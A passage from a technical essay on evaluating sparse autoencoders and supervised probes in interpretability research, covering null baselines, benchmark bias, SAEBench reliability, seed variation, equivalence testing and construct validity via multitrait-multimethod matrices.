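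Sparse probing shows a large gap between trained and untrained networks because each probing task fixes the concept in advance. Latents for single words can partly predict a person's profession or the sentiment of a review, but a trained network can also combine words in context. In an autointerp test, the describer can choose whatever concept fits the latent, so a latent for the word "tasks" may score as well as one for approaching deadlines. A network that has learned nothing can therefore get a good autointerp score, whereas the gap in probing shows that training made some concepts easier to find.

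### Choosing the null for the question

The network's weights, the dictionary and the link to the labels can each be learned in these experiments. Each null baseline removes what was learned in one of the three, so a method can pass one test and fail another. Supervised directions also need baselines.

| Question | Null for an SAE | Null for a supervised direction |
|---|---|---|
| Does the score depend on what the network learned? | The same kind of SAE, trained on an untrained network | The same probe, trained on an untrained network |
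| Does detection depend on the learned direction? | A frozen encoder, with the same search over latents | The best of many random directions, chosen with the same labels |
| Does editing depend on the learned direction? | A frozen decoder | A random direction of the same length |
| Could the readout have learned the labels by itself? | The whole search, rerun on a control task | The probe, retrained on a control task |

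For a supervised probe, the first row is the closest match to the experiments with random networks. Karvonen and colleagues report that probes on the raw activations of Pythia-1B had an accuracy of 94% after the network was trained and 84% before. The probes could therefore reach most of their accuracy on an untrained network, probably because the words in the text already reveal much about professions, products and languages. Training the network added ten points, reducing the error rate from 16% to 6%.

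Reporting a floor for only one method can make the wrong method look better. Suppose an SAE latent has an accuracy of 88% on the trained network and 70% on the untrained one, while a probe has 94% and 84%. The probe is the better detector, but someone who compared only the gains from training would prefer the SAE, which gained 18 points to the probe's ten. Raw accuracy is the right basis for choosing a detector, while the gains measure how much each score depends on what the network learned. The gains are also hard to compare directly, because a probe that starts at 84% can gain at most 16 points.

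## How the choice of benchmark decides the winner

Floors, rivals and ceilings make a score easier to interpret, but they can't correct a benchmark whose choice of concepts or metric favors one method. If the benchmark's scores are noisy enough, one method can also appear to win when there is no real difference between the methods.

### Concepts that someone has already named

Labelled benchmarks score a dictionary only on labelled concepts. If it has good latents for 80 of 100 labelled concepts and for 300 others, it loses to a probe on the missing 20. Adding baselines won't reveal the 300 unlabelled concepts, because the baselines are tested on the same 100.

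In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) base their defense of SAEs on this asymmetry. They distinguish tasks that start from a concept, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs, from tasks that look for one, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline. The concept found need not be new, since a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks. They point out that the best-known negative results for SAEs, including AxBench and the study of 113 datasets, came from tasks that start from a concept, while the positive results they cite came from tasks that look for one.

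They also argue that a latent's errors do less harm in discovery than in detection. A latent for surprise that misses half of the surprising headlines is a poor detector, but once it has suggested the idea, researchers can label headlines for surprise directly, test whether surprise predicts clicks, and ignore the latent. This is a good argument, but false leads also take time to label, so a benchmark for discovery should count how many suggestions testing confirms.

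Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers care mainly about known concepts, and that SAEs may still do well on them. A more serious worry is that the strength of the baselines explains SAEs' mixed results. SAEs lost on tasks with well-established simple methods and won on newer tasks, where the competing methods may have been weaker. Testing this explanation requires good baselines for discovery.

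### Baselines for discovery

One of the two main results that Peng and colleagues cite comes from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025). Its method trains an SAE on embeddings, vectors that summarize whole texts. A regression then picks the latents that best predict an outcome, and a language model describes them. On headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, 45 of the 60 resulting hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three rival methods.

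The search still uses labels, because it needs to know which headlines people clicked on. It also depends on the descriptions, since a description may predict the outcome less well than the latent does. Let $Z$ be 1 if the latent is active on a text, and $\hat{Z}$ be 1 if the text fits the description. Let $S$ be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with a value of 1 and texts with a value of 0. Movva and colleagues prove that

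$$S(\hat{Z})\;\ge\;S(Z)-\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[Z=0],\Pr[\hat{Z}=0])}.$$

For example, take a latent with $S(Z)=0.20$ that is active on 5% of texts, and a description that also fits 5% of texts. If precision and recall are both 0.9, the description is guaranteed a difference of at least 0.09. If both are 0.7, there is no guarantee, so the description has to be tested on new data.

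To measure how much a method misses, researchers have to build known answers into the data. Movva and colleagues did this with encyclopedia articles and congressional bills, marking a text as positive if it belonged to one of the most common topics. Their method's F1 score for recovering the topics was at least 0.06 higher than any rival's. But people had already named these topics, so even this test can't show how well the method finds unnamed concepts.

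In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted correlations by adding ten texts with an odd combination of traits, such as Croatian with many emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. Counting which SAE latents occurred together revealed the combination. A language model that read all the texts and listed correlations found it in only some of ten random orderings of the texts. However, only the SAE method had a counting step. A fairer baseline would have a language model tag each text separately, then count how often the tags occur together. This would cost more to run, which is an advantage for the SAE, but it would show whether the SAE method did better because of its dictionary or because of the counting.

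In another task, Jiang and colleagues looked for differences between the responses of two or more language models. The SAE found larger differences than language-model baselines, which cost two to eight times as much. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) improved the baseline in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. A language model listed the differences between each pair of responses, an algorithm grouped similar differences, and another prompt summarized each group. Kempf and colleagues also modified the SAE method and tested both methods on three pairs of models. The two methods predicted differences in new responses about equally well.

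The two methods still found different things. In one pair of models, only the language-model method detected that one model's responses were shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. In another, only the SAE method explicitly reported an increase in mathematical notation. Neither method found that a model had been trained to assume its user was female, because the assumption almost never showed in the responses.

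Kempf and colleagues also changed the metric. Jiang and colleagues had scored a hypothesis by how much more often the behavior appeared in one model than in the other. Let $f$ be the share of response pairs where the behavior appears more strongly on one side, and $a$ the share of those where it is the side that the hypothesis names. The net difference is then

$$f a-f(1-a)=f(2a-1).$$

A hypothesis about harmful advice applied to 3.4% of pairs and was always right, which gave it a net difference of 3.4 points. A hypothesis that applied to every pair and was right 51.7% of the time would get the same score, although it would be nearly useless for telling the models apart. Reporting $f$ and $a$ separately distinguishes the two hypotheses.

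These results suggest several baselines for discovery, each of which tests a different part of the SAE pipeline.

| Baseline | What a tie with the SAE would suggest |
|---|---|
| Word counts or a topic model | Vocabulary alone reveals the concepts |
| A language model that lists differences, with the results grouped and counted | The search doesn't need a dictionary |
| Entries or principal components of the same embeddings, with the same selection and descriptions | Selection and description matter more than the SAE |
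| A null dictionary of the same width and sparsity | The number of candidates matters more than what the SAE learned |
| The whole pipeline with shuffled outcomes | The findings are due to chance |

Peng and colleagues report that Movva and colleagues' method beat the kinds of baseline in the first three rows. But Kempf and colleagues' results show that a better design can improve the second kind a lot.

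### Concepts taken from the dictionary

A benchmark can also favor the SAE by taking its concepts from the SAE's own labels, because this leaves out any concepts the SAE missed. AxBench's concept list has this bias, although the SAE still lost.

The problem is worse when the benchmark compares several SAEs. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs and tested each one's steering on 100 descriptions of its own latents. An SAE with many latents for simple words was therefore tested on simple words, while one with more abstract latents got a harder test. Differences between two SAEs' scores reflect both how well they steer and how hard their concepts are.

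One solution is to run every method on two lists of concepts, one that people wrote without looking at any dictionary and one taken from the SAE dictionary's labels. If the SAE does much better relative to the probe on its own list than on the other, the difference shows how much the choice of concepts matters. A comparison of several SAEs should also test each one on the concepts from the others' lists.

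### Testing the tests

Even when the list of concepts is fair, the metric may not measure quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (David Chanin, May 2026) audits SAEBench by comparing its scores with known answers, tracking them during training, and recomputing them on the same SAE.

He trained 35 SAEs, five designs at seven sparsity levels each, on artificial activations from SynthSAEBench, where the true directions are known. He measured each SAE's true quality by matching its decoder vectors one-to-one with the true directions and averaging the cosine similarities of the pairs. The table shows the rank correlation between this measure and each of three SAEBench scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

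| Score | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features (1, 4 and 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (10, 100 and 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Removing an unwanted cue (10, 100 and 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Chanin tested a perfect dictionary, made of the true directions and the correct activations, and it ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on the score for removing an unwanted cue. This score otherwise looks acceptable with 10 latents, the standard setting, but with 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get worse scores.

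Sparse probing tracked quality fairly well but made the SAEs look almost perfect. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, while true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin next trained four SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, sparse probing and autointerp scores improved. But targeted probe perturbation got worse in all four SAEs when it deleted 50 or more latents, and the unwanted-cue score got worse in two of them even at the standard setting. Together with the results on artificial data, these declines are good reason to follow Chanin's advice and drop both scores, although training could in principle make an SAE worse at one task while improving it overall.

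He also damaged a working SAE by shuffling its decoder vectors, so that each latent wrote another latent's direction. Its autointerp score stayed at 0.790, and its probing accuracy with five latents fell only from 0.858 to 0.857, but its RAVEL score for editing fell from 0.697 to 0.290. The damaged SAE is therefore as good as the original for reading activations but much worse for changing them, and a comparison based only on autointerp or probing would not show the difference.

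When the four SAEs differed a lot in design and sparsity, SAEBench's scores ranked them similarly, with an average correlation of 0.44. For four variants of a single design, the Matryoshka SAE, the average fell to 0.08. SAEs that are nearly equal in quality will come out in a random order on any noisy test, so low agreement doesn't prove that the scores measure different things. Even so, when someone uses one score to choose among similar SAEs, the choice of score may largely determine which SAE wins.

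The choice of benchmark also affects comparisons with supervised methods. Researchers usually choose an SAE before comparing it with a probe, and a flawed benchmark can lead them to choose a weak SAE.

### Does readability predict steering?

The study of 90 SAEs tested whether autointerp scores can stand in for steering scores. It found a weak link overall, but the link varied with sparsity. Kendall's tau was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token and −0.22 among those with about 520, although each group had only 15 SAEs and the negative value could easily be chance. A team that tested only very sparse SAEs would have concluded that autointerp scores are a useful guide to steering.

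Wang and colleagues selected latents by their effect on next-word probabilities, which roughly doubled the steering score on Gemma-2-9B, from 0.142 to 0.289. After this selection, the overall correlation (tau) was 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.22, so a weak relationship is still possible. For each SAE, they also tried several subsets of latents and kept the one that steered best. Because they chose by outcome, the scores partly reflect luck, which could have weakened the correlation.

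Their selection improves steering by about 30% over selection by Arad and colleagues' output score, averaged over the three models. They report the improvement as 52.5%, which is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over unselected latents.

### The smallest reliable difference

In his remaining test, Chanin ran each benchmark five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. Any variation therefore came from the benchmark, for example from which texts it sampled.

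Let $s$ be the standard deviation over the five runs. If two SAEs get one run each, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2}\,s$. For a 95% test with a known standard deviation, one would multiply this by 1.96. Five runs give only a rough estimate, so the multiplier comes from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom and rises to 2.78. The minimum reliable difference is then

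$$|\Delta|^*=2.78\times\sqrt{2}\times s\approx 3.93\,s .$$

The table gives this threshold for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one latent, five datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
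| Removing an unwanted cue, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Suppose one SAE scores 0.75 on probing with one latent and another scores 0.72, each in a single run on the five datasets. The gap of 0.03 is below the threshold of 0.035, and the 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from −0.005 to 0.065. The SAEs may be equally good, or the first may be better by twice the observed gap. The result therefore shows neither a difference nor equality. (The trained SAE's lead over the frozen decoder in the previous section was also about 0.03, but those scores were averages over three training runs.)

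More runs would help. With $R$ runs of each SAE, the threshold becomes

$$|\Delta|^*_R=t_{2R-2}\times s\sqrt{2/R},$$

where $t_{2R-2}$ is the corresponding multiplier for $2R-2$ degrees of freedom. With $s=0.009$, this is about 0.020 for three runs and 0.013 for five. The audit's text gives lower thresholds, 1.6 and 1.0 times $s$, but the formula gives 2.3 and 1.5.

The threshold also depends on the SAE. For a smaller Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, $s$ was 0.004 on the same test, so a gap of 0.016 would be enough.

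### What changes when the SAE is retrained

Rerunning a benchmark on two SAEs measures the noise in that comparison. Papers usually claim that one method is better than another, which is a broader claim because a method could have produced a different SAE from the same data.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each latent in one SAE with one in the other to maximize average similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both matchings paired the same two latents, each time with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared. For smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and even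 among nine SAEs, about 35% of latents had no match in any of the others.

Some of the unmatched latents were easy to describe. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. Its cosine similarity to the closest latent in the other SAE was 0.10. A benchmark that included this concept would have favored whichever SAE happened to have the latent.

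The share of features that reappear across training runs varies widely with the setup. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Their matching rule was less strict because it compared only decoder vectors. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable with 64 active latents per token, but almost none were with 256. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that GPT-2 SAEs with about 60 active latents shared 75% of their features across seeds when trained with the standard penalty, compared with 43–47% for two designs that keep only the largest activations.

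Both SAEs can be good even when their overlap is low. Gerasimov and colleagues found that deleting unstable features damaged reconstruction much less than deleting stable ones, even when they deleted four times as many unstable features. The unstable features also covered similar regions of activation space in every run, although their individual directions differed. These differences may hardly affect a classifier that combines many latents, but the result of a test that allows only one latent can depend heavily on which directions the SAE happened to learn in that run.

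Chanin's results for Matryoshka SAEs are consistent with this. He trained each of the four variants from three seeds. For probing with one latent on five datasets, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variation in scores and the choice of variant for 5%, with the rest due to changes during training. A different variant scored best for each seed. On the 113 datasets, the seed accounted for only 8% of the variation and the variant for 27%, probably because good and bad luck on individual concepts partly cancels out over many tasks. The threshold of 0.035 leaves out the variation from retraining, so it is too low for a claim about a method.

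Difference-in-means has no random starting weights, so its direction changes only when the labelled examples change. Researchers comparing it with an SAE should therefore train the SAE from several seeds and also redraw the labelled examples for both methods, since those examples are used to choose the SAE's latents. If the examples stay fixed, difference-in-means will look more stable than it is.

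### Comparing the methods concept by concept

Some concepts are easy for every method and others are hard for all of them. If researchers compare only the two averages, this variation hides real differences. Since both methods face the same concepts, one can instead subtract their scores for each concept and analyze the differences $d_i$. With $n$ independent concepts, the standard error of the average difference is

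$$\text{SE}=\frac{\text{SD}(d_i)}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

Suppose each method's AUC has a standard deviation of 0.10 across 113 concepts, and the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.9. Treating the scores as two separate samples gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.026 for the difference in average AUC. Pairing them by concept reduces it to about 0.008, which makes a difference of 0.02 detectable without new data.

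But concepts are often not independent. SAEBench's 35 probing tasks come from only five datasets, and a method that handles one kind of text well may do well on all the tasks from that dataset. The calculation should therefore treat the dataset as the unit, for example by resampling whole datasets. The same applies to training seeds, because one lucky run can raise the scores for many concepts at once. Testing a hundred concepts on a single trained SAE provides good evidence about that SAE, but only one observation of how scores vary with retraining.

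### Showing that there is no difference

Papers on SAEs often conclude that two methods perform comparably, sometimes because a test showed no significant difference. But small or noisy experiments rarely detect a difference even when one exists, so by this standard the weakest experiments would most often lead to a conclusion of equality.

To support such a claim, researchers have to decide how large a difference would matter. They can then call the methods equivalent if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. The table applies a margin of 0.02 to probing with one latent and uses the same standard deviation of 0.009 per run.

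| Observed gap | Runs per SAE | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | 1 | −0.005 to 0.065 | Neither a difference nor equivalence |
| 0.030 | 5 | 0.017 to 0.043 | A difference, possibly too small to matter |
| 0.005 | 5 | −0.008 to 0.018 | Equivalent within the margin |
| 0.010 | 10 | 0.002 to 0.018 | A real difference, but too small to matter |

Researchers need to set the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they can choose one just wide enough to contain the interval. The right size depends on the use. For a monitor that reads millions of conversations, a loss of 0.01 in AUC might mean thousands of extra false alarms, while someone browsing a dictionary for ideas could accept a much larger loss. The margin also has to suit the scale of the score. On the 16-latent probing test where nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, almost all the dictionaries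 would count as equivalent with a margin of 0.02, even though their true quality differs widely.

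## Convergent and discriminant validity

A score can be precise and repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists have long dealt with this problem because they can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate and expect to show up in test scores. Construct validity is the extent to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that attribute. Researchers need it whenever no single criterion defines the attribute well enough to check the score against. Interpretability and a network's representation of "is in French" are both constructs in this sense.

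In one invented example, a test of proneness to anxiety correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or career plans. Both results support the test. If the test also correlated with social class, its agreement with the anxiety scale would be less convincing.

### Several traits, several methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into a procedure. A researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates every score with every other. Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same trait, and discriminant validity is a lack of agreement between measures of different traits. They apply four criteria to the resulting matrix, in this order:

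1. Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate well above zero.
2. These correlations should be higher than those between scores that share neither trait nor method.
3. They should also be higher than those between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations with each other whichever methods the researcher uses.

The first criterion concerns convergence, and the other three concern discrimination. Tests fail the third criterion most often, because every score depends on a method as well as a trait. Shared method variance is variation that two sets of scores have in common because of the measurement method, regardless of what the scores were supposed to measure.

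Campbell and Fiske found a severe case in 1934 data on pupils' ratings of their classmates. The ratings for courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, but each correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test for the same trait. Pupils would produce this pattern if they based every rating on a generally good or bad impression of the classmate. Someone who had only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children tend to be honest.

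The methods also have to differ. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with a continuum in between. If two SAEs trained from different seeds both have a latent for French, that is evidence of reliability. But a feature that recurs across runs may still not mean what its description says, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out.

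### A matrix for probes and latents

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher scores the same texts for legal language, negative sentiment and requests for advice, using a linear probe and an SAE latent for each concept. The correlations between the two methods for the same concept are in bold.

| | Probe, legal | Probe, negative | Probe, advice | Latent, legal | Latent, negative | Latent, advice |
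|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, legal | 1 | | | | | |
| Probe, negative | 0.65 | 1 | | | | |
| Probe, advice | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1 | | | |
| Latent, legal | **0.57** | 0.24 | 0.21 | 1 | | |
| Latent, negative | 0.25 | **0.52** | 0.27 | 0.10 | 1 | |
| Latent, advice | 0.22 | 0.26 | **0.56** | 0.08 | 0.12 | 1 |

The bold values average 0.55, so the methods converge. They are also well above the correlations between a probe and a latent for different concepts, which average 0.24. The third criterion holds for the latents but fails for the probes, whose scores for different concepts correlate at 0.65 on average. The fourth criterion holds, since negative sentiment and advice are always the most correlated pair and legal language and advice the least. This is weak evidence, because with three concepts two random orders would match one time in six.

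The probes therefore seem to share something besides their concepts. The three concepts may tend to occur together in these texts. The researcher can check this by correlating the human labels, though the low correlations between the latents already make it less likely. Or the probes may all respond to text length, for example because the positive training examples for all three concepts were longer than the negative ones.

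To test this, the researcher measures the length $\ell$ of each text and calculates what the correlation between two scores $x$ and $y$ would be among texts of equal length:

$$r_{xy\cdot\ell}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{x\ell}\,r_{y\ell}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{x\ell}^2)(1-r_{y\ell}^2)}}$$

Suppose each probe correlates with length at 0.80 and each latent at 0.30. Controlling for length then lowers the correlation between two probes from 0.65 to 0.03, while the correlation between a probe and a latent for the same concept stays almost unchanged, at 0.54. Length would therefore explain nearly all of the agreement among the probes but very little of the agreement between a probe and its matching latent. Length might stand in for something else, such as the website a text came from, so an experiment would be stronger evidence. The researcher could add neutral sentences to the same texts and see whether all three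 probe scores rise. A checklist in *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), which covers social measures based on text embeddings, gives a near-zero correlation with document length as an example of good discriminant evidence.

Noise can also make a method look worse on the third criterion. Random error in a latent's scores lowers its correlation with the probe but doesn't affect the correlations among the probes. If the reliability of the scores is $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$, the correlation without random error would be

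$$\frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}.$$

Correcting for reliabilities of 0.95 for the probes and 0.60 for the latents raises the same-concept correlation from 0.55 to 0.73, but raises the correlation between probes only from 0.65 to 0.68. The third criterion now holds, although 0.68 is still suspiciously high for unrelated concepts. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) criticize the original procedure for relying on uncorrected correlations and lacking significance tests. They instead measure each combination of trait and method with several indicators, estimate the correlations without measurement error, and test each criterion formally.

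The required size of the gap is a matter of convention. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave two personality questionnaires to 18 language models and required same-trait correlations to exceed different-trait correlations by at least 0.40 on average. The invented matrix would fail this test, with a gap of 0.31 between the methods. But two questionnaires are similar methods, so agreement between them is closer to reliability than agreement between a probe and a latent would be.

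### Correlating over texts, features or models

Correlations always run over a set of objects, and the choice of objects determines which question they answer.

| Objects | Question | Should agree | Should not agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Is this feature the concept? | A latent for French and human labels for French | A latent for French and text length |
| Features | Does this score measure interpretability? | Autointerp scores and people's ratings | Autointerp scores and how often a feature is active |
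| Methods or models | Do these benchmarks measure one thing? | Two benchmarks for the same ability | Benchmarks for unrelated abilities |

Answering one question doesn't answer the others. A latent can track French closely across texts even if the autointerp score is useless for ranking latents. The score could also rank latents correctly within one dictionary and still be a poor way to compare dictionaries.

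### Accurate probes that respond to something else

For a single feature, high accuracy is no evidence of discriminant validity. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows this with a target concept $T$ and a nuisance $N$, each equal to 0 or 1, and two scores:

$$s_1=T,\qquad s_2=T+\alpha N\quad(0<\alpha<1)$$

Both scores rank every positive example above every negative one, so both have an AUC of 1. Only the second score changes when the nuisance changes and the target stays fixed.

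Klein tested how much this matters in practice with probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one setting, the probes had to detect whether a restaurant review was positive about the service, with the reviewer's opinion of the food as the nuisance. The two opinions matched in 90% of the training examples. Klein then took pairs of reviews in which a person had changed only the opinion of the food, and divided the average change in the service score by the score gap between reviews with good and bad service. A value of 0 means no net response to the food, and 1 means changing the food opinion shifts the score as much as changing the service opinion would.

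Nine probes on Qwen were statistically equivalent in accuracy to the most accurate one, but their values ranged from 0.54 to 0.83. Replacing neutral words with synonyms, as a placebo, had little effect. Convergent evidence didn't separate the good probes from the bad ones either, because every near-best probe responded fully when the opinion of the service changed. Across the study's main settings, the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity to the nuisance ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, so a probe's accuracy doesn't predict its sensitivity to the nuisance, even roughly.

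The sensitivity came mostly from the training data. When target and nuisance were uncorrelated in training, the net effect was small in most settings. Where balanced data aren't available, researchers can choose the probe that does best on development examples where target and nuisance disagree. For Qwen on the restaurant reviews, this lowered the average sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 and reduced AUC by about 0.01. Adding candidate probes from which Klein had removed the nuisance direction lowered the average to 0.34.

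Klein didn't test SAE latents, but the same edits would work for them. A latent chosen with the same labels might respond less to food than a probe does, an advantage that AUC can't detect. A good result would apply only to the nuisance tested because, as Campbell and Fiske say of traits, nobody can show that a measure is distinct from everything else.

Difference-in-means directions can share method variance because researchers construct their examples in similar ways. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) computed such directions for six concepts. A single component explained 68–97% of the variance among them, which the paper attributes to a common signal that the prompt had been modified. The weight vectors of trained probes for the same concepts were nearly at right angles to each other, with an average absolute cosine below 0.06 in every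 model. This is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that the probes' scores are unrelated. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the scores from $w_1$ and $w_2$ is

$$\frac{w_1^{\top}\Sigma\,w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^{\top}\Sigma\,w_1)(w_2^{\top}\Sigma\,w_2)}},$$

which can be high for perpendicular vectors if activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The matrix should therefore contain correlations between scores, and cosines are no substitute.

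Martorell and Bianchi (2026) come close to a full multitrait-multimethod design in *Don't Ask*. They measured wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight chat models, using difference-based probes and the models' own ratings from 0 to 9, over 100 conversations per model. After the rating question, a rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own concept in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and concept. About 8 would be expected by chance, since there are four probes. A more sensitive test, based on the sizes of the associations, found that ratings were slightly more strongly associated with the matching probe. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the happiness rating rose by 0.77 standard deviations per standard deviation of the interest probe, but by only 0.10 per standard deviation of the wellbeing probe.

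Asking for a rating, the second method, also moved the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did asking about the length of the last response. Probe scores taken before the question were only weakly related to the ratings. The matrix therefore can't show whether the ratings or the probes are at fault, though the probes passed two separate checks, one of them based on steering.

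A similar matrix can record the effects of steering, with one row for each steered concept and one column for each concept that might change. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) did this with SAE features for known concepts. Steering a feature changed its own concept as expected, but also significantly changed others.

### Testing readability and faithfulness scores

In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) applied these ideas to the scores themselves. They scored 100 random neurons and 100 random SAE latents from the middle layer of Pythia-70M in many ways, then correlated the scores across features.

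Their faithfulness scores measure how much the model's output changes after an edit to the activation $h$. One kind of edit pushes the activation slightly along the feature's direction $v$. The other removes the feature, which for a linear feature means

$$h'=h-\frac{v\cdot h}{v\cdot v}\,v .$$

The researchers measured the change in output using the model's loss, the difference between its next-token distributions, or the score of the predicted or correct token. This gave seven faithfulness scores, since one combination was too slow to compute. Their readability scores measure how similar in meaning a set of tokens is, using either the tokens that activate the feature most or those the feature promotes in the output. They also included an autointerp score.

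Li and colleagues first removed unreliable scores, keeping only those with a correlation of at least 0.9 between two runs and a consistency of at least 0.9 across different batches of text. Four scores failed. The autointerp score varied too much between runs, while one faithfulness score and two readability scores based on word co-occurrence varied too much between batches.

Starting with reliability makes sense, because random error limits how strongly two scores can correlate. The highest correlation we can expect is $\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$, where $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two scores. If both are 0.9, the limit is also 0.9, so a low correlation means that the scores measure different things. But two scores with reliabilities of 0.1 can't be expected to correlate above 0.1, so they would seem to have excellent discriminant validity only because they are mostly noise.

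The filter also removed the autointerp score, which was useful. Three people rated the same 200 features for readability, without knowing which method each came from, and their ratings agreed well (Kendall's tau of 0.72 to 0.81). The autointerp score had a tau of 0.54 with their ratings of the input side, almost the same as the 0.56 of the best score that passed the filter. Averaging several autointerp runs might have been better than dropping the score, though one run was already expensive at about a dollar per feature.

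The surviving scores gave the following results:

| Scores compared | Correlation (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|
| Different faithfulness scores | About 0.5 on average |
| Readability and faithfulness | 0.0 to 0.3 |
| Readability of inputs and of outputs | Below 0.15 |

The first two rows support treating readability and faithfulness as different constructs. But faithfulness scores agreed more when they used the same kind of edit or the same output measure, which suggests shared method variance. In the last row, input and output readability are less related to each other than some readability scores are to faithfulness, so they should count as two constructs, which is a problem for anyone who reports a single readability score. A latent can activate on a clear set of words and promote an unclear one, or the reverse.

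Newer results on reliability are worse. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested four autointerp scores on SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They measured reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

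When they randomly drew new example texts from the same corpus, this share was 0.18 and 0.07 for the detection score, in which a judge decides which passages activate the feature. For the score based on predicting activity token by token, it was slightly below zero. Rewording the descriptions had a much smaller effect, leaving the share at 0.82 to 0.93 for the two scores. The ten best features in one draw had almost no reliable overlap with the ten best in another.

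With a reliability of 0.18, an autointerp score could correlate at no more than about 0.42 with a perfectly reliable measure. A weak correlation between autointerp scores and steering success across individual latents would therefore be hard to interpret. Averages over many latents are more stable, but van der Ben and colleagues found that choices in the scoring procedure still accounted for more variance than the design of the SAE. Researchers should score the same features on several draws of text and report the agreement before correlating autointerp scores with another measure.

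### One supervised concept against a hundred latents

Li and colleagues also used their scores to compare methods. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish harmful questions from random text, then compared this one supervised concept with the averages for the 100 neurons and the 100 SAE latents. The supervised concept did best on all the scores they show, and the neurons did worst. They concluded that the average SAE concept is of lower quality than supervised ones.

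The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because it contains only one supervised concept, which the researchers chose. On any single score, a randomly chosen latent would also beat the average latent about half the time. The SAE's concepts varied widely in quality. One of the best was active on compass directions, such as "north" and "eastern", while one of the worst was active on "task", "carbohydrates" and "musician". The crowdworker ratings in *Sparse Feature Circuits* showed that selection alone can produce a large gap.

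Several baselines would show whether supervision made the difference.

| Missing baseline | Explanation it would test |
|---|---|
| Many supervised concepts, sampled from a list | Harmful questions are an unusually easy concept to read |
| The SAE latent that the same labels select | The choice of feature matters more than the method |
| Harmless questions as the negative examples | The classifier detects questions, whether or not they are harmful |
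| A classifier trained to separate two batches of random text | Any trained direction gets a good score |
| A random direction, with edits of the same size | Any edit of that size changes the output as much |
| The same classifier on an untrained Pythia-70M | The words in the examples make the concept readable, with no help from what the network learned |

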